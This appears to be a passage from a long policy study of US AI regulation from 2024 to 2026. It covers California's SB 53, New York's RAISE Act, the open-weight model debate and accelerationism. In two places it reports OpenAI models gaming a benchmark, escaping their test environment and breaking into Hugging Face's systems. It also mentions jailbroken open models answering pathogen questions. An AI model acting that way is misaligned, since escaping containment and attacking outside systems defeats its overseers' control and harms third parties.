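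The promoters' most damaging misjudgement may have been about Newsom. In late August, Wiener told KQED (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*) that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, and that he was confident of a fair hearing. After the veto, he said the governor's office had never engaged with his while the bill was moving through the legislature. If so, he was making concessions to satisfy a governor who had not told him what he wanted, and the promoters could have seen this as a warning before the final vote.

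Understanding the opposition better might not have saved the bill. Wiener could not have matched Conway's history with Newsom in a single summer. He could perhaps have pressed for the governor's terms before conceding so much, or delayed the bill for a year, but Newsom might have refused to name any. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group to advise on new rules, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead it.

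## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025

SB 53 is a California law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and leave certain employees free to report dangers. Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

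SB 53 involved the same author, the same governor and many of the same opponents as the 2024 bill. But Wiener changed both how he dealt with opponents and how much he asked of developers, so it is hard to know which change got the bill signed.

### The governor's working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise him on rules for frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li, whose article against SB 1047 had influenced members of Congress; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both backed the vetoed SB 1047, reviewed the working group's draft, which came out in March 2025. The group then received more than 60 sets of comments, at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society.

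The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June. It took no position on any bill. It started from the premise that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and disclose little of it. A 2024 index had given major developers an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about what their models do once in use. The report compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, which had kept from the public research on the harm their products did, but added that AI companies do not necessarily share those industries' motives.

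The group's motto was "trust but verify". Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, and outsiders would check them. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and developers would report harmful incidents to the government, starting with a narrow list. The group advised against using general measures of company size to decide which developers a law should cover, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. It also advised against relying on training compute alone.

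Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The working group supplied one, and added in June that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since March. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. A legislator could therefore follow the group's advice closely and still drop liability, the most controversial part of SB 1047.

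### Redrafting the bill

When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 on 28 May, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that anyone had come to support regulating frontier AI. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents.

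The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill on 16 July with amendments that added yearly outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down its own model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee also exempted developers with annual revenue below $100 million.

Both sides now argued from the working group's report. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched each of the bill's main duties to a passage in the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups replied that the bill departed from the report by covering developers based on their resources rather than the risk of their models. They also quoted Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models. They had a point, since Li and her colleagues had advised against thresholds of this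 kind. But a law based on risk could also cover small companies, and opponents of SB 1047 had spent much of 2024 warning about the burden on start-ups. The trade groups may have been sincere, but they were asking for a law that was broader in this respect than the one they opposed.

### Who supported it and who still objected

By 11 September, more than 50 organisations had registered support for SB 53 and nine had registered opposition, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The supporters included labour unions, parents' groups, AI safety organisations and the University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute. Five business groups opposed the bill outright, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more opposed it unless amended, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade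 group for technology companies. By comparison, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

Anthropic was the first large developer to endorse SB 53. It had become more favourable to SB 1047 only late, after winning amendments, but this time it gave Wiener technical help and wrote a letter of support. In the letter, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programmes.

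OpenAI tried to narrow the bill's effect instead. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text includes a small part of what he asked for. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule, but only if that rule is at least as strict as SB 53. Google took no public position, and Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it.

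These companies had about as much power and legitimacy in 2025 as a year earlier, but their claims had become less urgent. A disclosure law threatened them with much smaller losses than a duty to prevent disasters, so they had less reason to fight it in public. Transformer reported that opponents now made most of their complaints in Wiener's office. In salience terms, some definitive opponents had become dominant stakeholders again. They were still active in politics, and that summer Meta and Andreessen Horowitz each backed a new super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

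### What the late bargaining cost

The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened the bill on 29 August, and floor amendments weakened it further on 5 September. Together, these changes removed much of what the privacy committee had added in July. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which change, so the best evidence of who wanted what is the July letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies.

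The final text includes many of the changes requested in that letter. The trade groups had objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covered, and the law leaves this to the Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology. They also largely got three other changes they had wanted: less detail in published safety plans, an exclusion for information already available to the public, and some protection for honest mistakes in developers' statements. Wiener, who had heard the trade groups in 2024 but refused them on their main point, bargained with them in 2025.

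Lawmakers narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections more than the trade groups had requested in their letter. The groups did not want the bill to define contractors as employees, but they suggested that it could protect both under a new term, "covered person". The final text leaves out contractors and protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. It does not protect outside testers, who may be the first to find a dangerous fault. Somebody else may have asked for the narrower protections in private.

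The July draft required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, but the final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. If so, a warning would be most useful to the state before anyone is hurt.

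| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release of unreasonably risky models | No duty of care | No duty of care |
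| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Similar deadlines, fewer kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles |
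| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The table shows two rounds of losses. By July, Wiener had already responded to the veto by leaving out the duty of care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the shutdown requirement. Later bargaining removed the bill's audits, its protection for contractors and early warning of stolen models, and cut its maximum fine by nine-tenths. Losing the audits probably mattered most, because outside checks were the "verify" half of the working group's motto. Developers may also redact trade secrets from their published plans. SB 1047 would have given the state power to read the redacted parts, but SB 53 does not.

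The July draft of SB 53 capped the fine for the least serious violations at $10,000 and gave a developer 30 days to correct its first such violation. The final law has a single cap of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The trade groups therefore complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, while other critics thought $1 million was far too little for a disaster that kills 50 people. The second complaint is partly misplaced, because the fine applies to a missing report, a false statement or a failure to follow the developer's own plan, and SB 53 does not change existing law on liability for the harm itself.

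### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed the final bill 59–7 on 12 September and the Senate accepted it 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The votes on SB 1047 in 2024 had been 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, so opposition fell by more than half in the Assembly but barely changed in the Senate.

The governor's office changed more than the Senate did between SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener said the office had kept its distance from SB 1047, but on SB 53 he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

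Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on the first reason he gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that it covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. His second reason, that SB 1047 would apply strict rules even to basic functions, is more consistent with signing SB 53, which has no rules about what a model may do.

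### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got a stronger bill through New York's legislature. It required large developers to write safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, including those that had raised the risk of serious harm without yet causing any. State officials could read most of the redacted parts of a plan. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The AI industry later ran a well-funded election campaign against Bores.

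Hochul then stated her terms for signing, which Newsom had not done in 2024. In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislators promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and Bores settled on a version that mostly follows California's law but keeps several of his provisions.

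Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to the bill's "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The state Senate passed the amendments 58–1 in January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

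The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue. They also cut the fines. When Hochul's office announced the deal, it put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports stayed. New York's law also gained provisions that California's lacks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists disclosure of a developer's ownership among the additions, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. In California, trade groups had made the attorney general's more limited rule-making power one of their main targets, and they got it removed.

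Wiener's concessions probably also affected the New York negotiation. California's law gave Hochul a milder text to offer in place of Bores's. It may have helped Bores too, because Hochul could hardly ask for California's law and also argue that New York needed no law.

### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the RAISE Act does not apply until 1 January 2027. Federal attempts to override both laws could still change what they require.

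The first official accounts of how SB 53 is working are due on 1 January 2027. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature a yearly anonymised summary of safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must advise on whether the law still covers the right developers. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential. For now, it is much easier for outsiders to check whether a developer has published a safety plan than whether it has followed the plan.

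Whistleblowers may provide some of the missing evidence. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, employees who suffer retaliation can sue the developer without waiting for the attorney general to act.

### Two explanations for the law's success

One explanation for why SB 53 became law after SB 1047 failed is that Wiener worked with experts and former opponents. He based the main part of SB 53 on the report by the governor's experts, and he negotiated with trade groups that had helped defeat SB 1047. Li's role made the report especially useful, because people who had quoted her against SB 1047 could not easily dismiss a bill that followed much of her working group's advice.

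The other explanation is that SB 53 passed because it required little that developers were not already doing. Much of the evidence comes from the bill's supporters. Its sponsors described the duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as putting voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic made the same point in its letter. Most frontier developers, though not Meta, had also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to write similar documents but not to publish them in full.

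The bill is as modest as these supporters said, though they had good reason to make it sound that way while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. It sets no standard that a safety plan must meet, and a developer can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Making a voluntary practice compulsory still has some value. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, but under SB 53 it would have to do so in public. It can also face a fine for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Transformer suggested that published plans could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which would restore a little of the liability that Wiener had given up. The value of these changes depends on how many developers would otherwise have cut back their safety work, which nobody knows.

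The second explanation seems to account for more of what happened. Wiener had also engaged with his opponents in 2024, and lost. He refused then to give up developers' legal responsibility for preventing disasters, but he left it out in 2025. Events in New York also support this explanation, since the legislature passed a stricter bill and the governor insisted on something much closer to California's.

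Even so, a modest bill could have failed without Newsom's support, and Wiener knew much better what Newsom wanted after the working group reported. The late concessions to the trade groups are harder to defend. Wiener gave up the audits, but the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill at the end. That concession was unnecessary if Newsom would have signed the July draft, which included the audits, but he has not said whether he would have.

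## Advocates of open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

Advocates of open-weight models agree that governments should not stop developers from publishing weights, but for very different reasons. They include professors, non-profits, start-ups, venture capitalists, Meta and Nvidia, and several Chinese companies share their interest. The advocates made some of the best arguments against SB 1047, which would have held developers partly responsible for copies that other people had altered. SB 53 avoided most of that dispute because it imposes no duty to prevent harm.

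### The arguments

People who otherwise agree about the risks of AI disagree about open weights. Publishing a model's weights takes control away from its developer and gives it to everyone else, so people's views on it depend on whether they are more afraid of the developer or of what others might do with the model.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. Advocates accept this. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

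Users can also remove the safeguards that developers train into a model, sometimes in minutes, according to Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer was correct or more useful than information available in a library.

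The signatories first argue that open models save money. Universities, small companies and public bodies can adapt an existing model instead of training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They can also keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can cut them off. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and lets a few providers control a critical technology. This is also a safety argument, because anyone who expects a company or government to abuse advanced AI has a reason to want it widely available.

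Openness also allows outside research. The non-profit EleutherAI trains and publishes models, and its paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* treats reproducibility and transparency as necessary for safe and accountable AI. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, but paying customers normally see only its outputs.

In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presented this as a live test of the argument that capable models are dangerous to release. But the models that escaped were closed, so the incident is better evidence of what AI can now do than of the added risk of releasing models openly. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs,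 closed commercial models refused for security reasons, so it used open models instead. This supports the advocates more directly, although developers of closed models could fix the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement that the company published in late July. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

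The signatories' favourite comparison, with open-source software, has a similar weakness. Many people can inspect open software and find its flaws, and users install the repaired version because they want it. But a person who has downloaded a model to build a weapon will keep the old copy. The comparison works fairly well for accidental faults and for defending computer systems, but poorly for deliberate misuse.

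### From "regulatory capture" to a federal consultation

In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Days later, he and Andrew Ng were among the signatories of a Mozilla-organised statement arguing that openness makes AI safer.

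This framing united people with little else in common, since a student, a start-up founder and a Meta executive could all oppose regulatory capture. It fitted the facts less well, because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave similar warnings about catastrophe but had no frontier model to protect. Meta was itself one of the world's largest technology companies, and it earned its money from advertising, so free AI models threatened its rivals' revenue more than its own.

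The argument that regulation favors large AI companies may be right even when it is self-interested. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. In September 2026, Bolt (2026) was still accusing large AI companies of using federal rules to limit open models, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, an article on the conservative site Townhall.

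President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a consultation in February 2024, received more than 300 comments, and reported that July. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict open weights immediately or to rule out restrictions permanently. As Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains, it proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act on the findings.

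NTIA assessed open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This test favoured the advocates in 2024, when an open model could add little to what a determined person could find by searching. It favours them less as models improve, so their victory may not last.

A consultation also suits academics and non-profits better than a legislative fight does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations and proposals related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research than businesses did. NTIA had no bill to defend and did not have to act immediately, so it heard the advocates and mostly agreed with them. President Trump revoked Biden's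 order in January 2025, before the government had built much of the monitoring that NTIA wanted.

### Meta closes up as Chinese laboratories open

Meta was the most powerful advocate of open weights in 2024. When it released Llama 3.1 that July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI and pointed out that selling access to models was not Meta's business. But in an interview three months earlier, he had said that Meta would not release a model if a new capability made doing so irresponsible.

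In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was also spending much more on AI by then, which gave it a commercial reason to stop sharing the results with competitors. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. Meta still signed the July 2026 letter, so its lobbying for the freedom to publish weights is no longer a good guide to what it will publish.

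Chinese companies had meanwhile become the main suppliers of open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model with open weights and results close to those of OpenAI's best public model. According to The ATOM Project, a campaign for stronger American open models, about 20 laboratories each in China and the United States were releasing good open models by November 2025, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

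After DeepSeek's success, the debate in Washington shifted from whether companies should publish weights to whose weights the world would use. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the federal government should encourage open models and left developers to decide whether to release their weights. Advocates who had asked the government in 2024 not to restrict open models could now cite federal policy in support of their position.

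### The fight over restrictions in 2026

The most serious attempt at restriction targeted Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American users who lacked a government licence. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had since approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

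The idea returned in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that officials were considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

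The industry's letter opposed "premature restrictions on open models" in general, without mentioning China. It asked for cheaper computing for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and protection for lawful distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the signatories had reason to worry because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5.

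None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios observed that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, so it gains when people want to run more models. Google and OpenAI seem to be exceptions, though signing did not oblige them to release anything. Masnick (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that they reconsidered because their absence had become the focus of attention.

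According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign. Some critics accused it of wanting a ban, which Amodei denied. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

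Masnick claimed in a headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". This is exaggerated but has some basis. Amodei believes that distillation and American chips help Chinese companies stay near the frontier, so his measures would probably weaken the best open models, even though anyone could still download them.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not blacklisted the Chinese laboratories by mid-October. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, publicly supported open weights. The advocates' letter may have helped, but the administration had already held back in June for diplomatic reasons.

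Members of Congress turned to narrower measures. One House bill would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", and a section of the Senate's defence bill would keep listed Chinese models out of the Defense Department. The Senate text also covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones, so an American company that built on one could lose military customers. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

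Broader safety bills could restrict open weights whatever their origin. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would let the federal government block dangerous models. A regulator can correct a mistake about a closed model by ordering its withdrawal, but for an open model only the decision before release counts, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that covers copies that other people have modified, it will reopen the argument over SB 1047.

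Opposition to such limits was already organised. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models determines how long developers can control access to a dangerous ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

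These estimates measure different abilities and have different dates. Epoch published its figure on 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither estimate covers the stronger models that companies have not released. Still, the gap is months rather than years in both.

Advocates can reasonably conclude that a purely American restriction would achieve little, because it would remove Ergo and leave the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro online. But a short gap between closed and open models also means that, once an ability appears in a closed model, defenders have only a few months to repair software and prepare before anyone can download something similar. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons.

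With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a safeguard meant to survive release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, leaving users less to unlock. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because a model that programs well can infer much of hacking without being trained on it.

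The method may work better in biology, which depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. This addresses the problem of removable safeguards, but nobody has shown that it works on frontier models.

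### The groups inside the coalition

The table codes each group as federal officials probably saw it during NTIA's consultation in early 2024 and again in July 2026, when the administration was considering limits on Chinese models.

| Group | What it mainly wants | Main source of power | Early 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Weights to study, affordable computing | Prestige and evidence | Dominant | Dependent |
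| Non-profits such as EleutherAI | Freedom to publish, reproducible research | Little of their own | Discretionary | Dependent |
| Start-ups such as Hugging Face and Mistral | Models to adapt, host or sell services around | Little of their own | Discretionary | Dependent |
| Meta | Freedom to decide release by release | Money, lobbyists, users | Dominant | Dominant |
| Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz | Low costs for the companies they fund | Money, political access | Dominant | Definitive |
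| Nvidia | More demand for its chips | Money, control of scarce chips | Dominant | Definitive |
| Chinese laboratories | American users and worldwide influence | The best open models | Barely noticed | Dangerous |

Most groups gained urgency when restrictions came closer, as SB 1047's opponents had in the summer of 2024. Meta is coded differently because its newest model was closed, so a restriction on open weights would have harmed it less than before. Academics lost some power because officials worried about Chinese competition had less use for their evidence than NTIA had, though this is the least certain judgement in the table.

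"Dangerous" is a technical term here, and it applies because officials who accused Chinese companies of copying American models did not see those companies as legitimate. Other Americans disagreed, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said American firms should be free to use Chinese models and called claims of hidden backdoors a misconception.

Nvidia's own legitimacy came into question in December, when members of both parties asked Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it. The accusation is about Nvidia's conduct, not the safety of open weights, but legislators may not separate the two.

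Groups that make similar arguments can also want different rules. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, which partly exempts open-source models, EleutherAI stressed science and accountability. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, a start-up that released image generators, stressed commercial developers who build on open models. An exemption for non-commercial research would help EleutherAI far more than Stability AI.

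### Did safety advocates make enemies of possible allies?

Some members of the coalition do work that safety advocates need. EleutherAI co-wrote one of the most promising studies of safeguards for open models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, also signed the July 2026 letter. These organisations see restrictions on open weights as a threat to safety research, and promoters of safety governance misread their objections if they treat them as only those of Meta or Andreessen Horowitz.

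SB 1047 is the best evidence for the charge. Its rules on modified copies gave university researchers a reason to fear losing access to Llama, and Scott Wiener's amendments did not resolve that objection. The University of California supported SB 53 the next year, but the university hoped to host the bill's computing cluster, so its support is weak evidence that other academics had changed their minds.

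Promoters could have made separate offers, such as guaranteeing researchers access to powerful models, paying for their computing, or exempting models below a stated level of capability. Amodei's testing proposal includes such an exemption, for models like those from start-ups and academia. These offers would probably have won over some academics and non-profits, the groups with the least power. Investors and chip companies would still have had the money to oppose a bill, but they would have lost much of the legitimacy they get from scientists' support.

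Both promoters and the coalition's own members treated the coalition as a single group. The members chose to sign the same letter, and the larger companies among them gained from their association with universities' natural allies. Some of the coalition's supporters also treated the other side as a single group when they described Anthropic's call for testing as a call for a ban.

More courteous and careful consultation would not have resolved the disagreement over irreversible release. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That can be a sensible rule for a closed model, because its developer can respond after the first serious incident. With an open model, the people who caused the incident still have their copies. Amodei therefore wants tests that could stop a release before anyone is harmed, and a developer who insists on waiting for demonstrated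 harm cannot accept them.

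## Accelerationists and the attempt to override state AI laws

Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that most safety regulation is harmful. In 2022, the best-known accelerationist group was a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users. By 2025, people who agreed with them about regulation were advising the president, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. It mainly sought preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

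The fight over preemption reversed the usual positions, because the promoters of preemption wanted fewer rules and their opponents, including governors and parents' groups, wanted to keep the state laws. If safety bills fail because their promoters ignore opponents, attempts to remove safety rules should fail for the same reason.

### What accelerationists believe

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022, when the Twitter user Beff Jezos announced it. The first replies mixed praise, criticism and confusion, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work and tries to do the most good with limited resources. Jezos said of effective altruists that the founders had "decided to troll them a bit", in a conversation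 transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate energy, and that this tendency produces life, evolution and intelligence. They treat companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to where they are useful. They take a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to mean that a population adapts faster when its members vary more, and conclude that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. They add that regulators rely on simple models and on information that becomes less accurate as it passes up a hierarchy.

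The physics does little to support the conclusion, because what nature tends to do doesn't settle what people should do. One reader of the essay compared its reasoning to that of a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. The point about regulators' ignorance is much stronger, and economists have made it for decades without appealing to thermodynamics. But the appeal to Fisher is awkward when applied to AI, because natural selection improves a population by eliminating its failures. That is tolerable when a failed start-up loses its investors' money, but much less so when a failed experiment could harm people who had no part in it.

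Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and put Jezos and bayeslord first in a list of "patron saints". He described "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a decades-long campaign against technology, but said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

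The two texts differ on the place of humans. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they could welcome a future that belongs to machine minds. Andreessen insists that machines work for people. Someone who fears human extinction therefore disagrees with Andreessen mainly about facts, but disagrees with the post-human wing of e/acc about values too.

Andreessen's best argument is that slowing AI will lead to deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. Regulators easily neglect these deaths because people harmed by a bad product can be identified and can sue, while nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. His main example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution stifled. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about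 2 per cent of the value they create. If that is right, the public bears most of the loss when innovation slows.

This shows that delay sacrifices benefits, but not that those benefits outweigh the risk. Nordhaus estimated how the benefits of technology are divided between companies and everybody else, not the size of the harms. The market discipline that Andreessen relies on also works only after customers have seen a product fail, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. In an essay that June, Andreessen had dismissed this possibility, arguing that AI is software with no goals of its own. His argument became harder to believe after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since the break-in did not require any wish to do harm.

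### One federal rule instead of fifty

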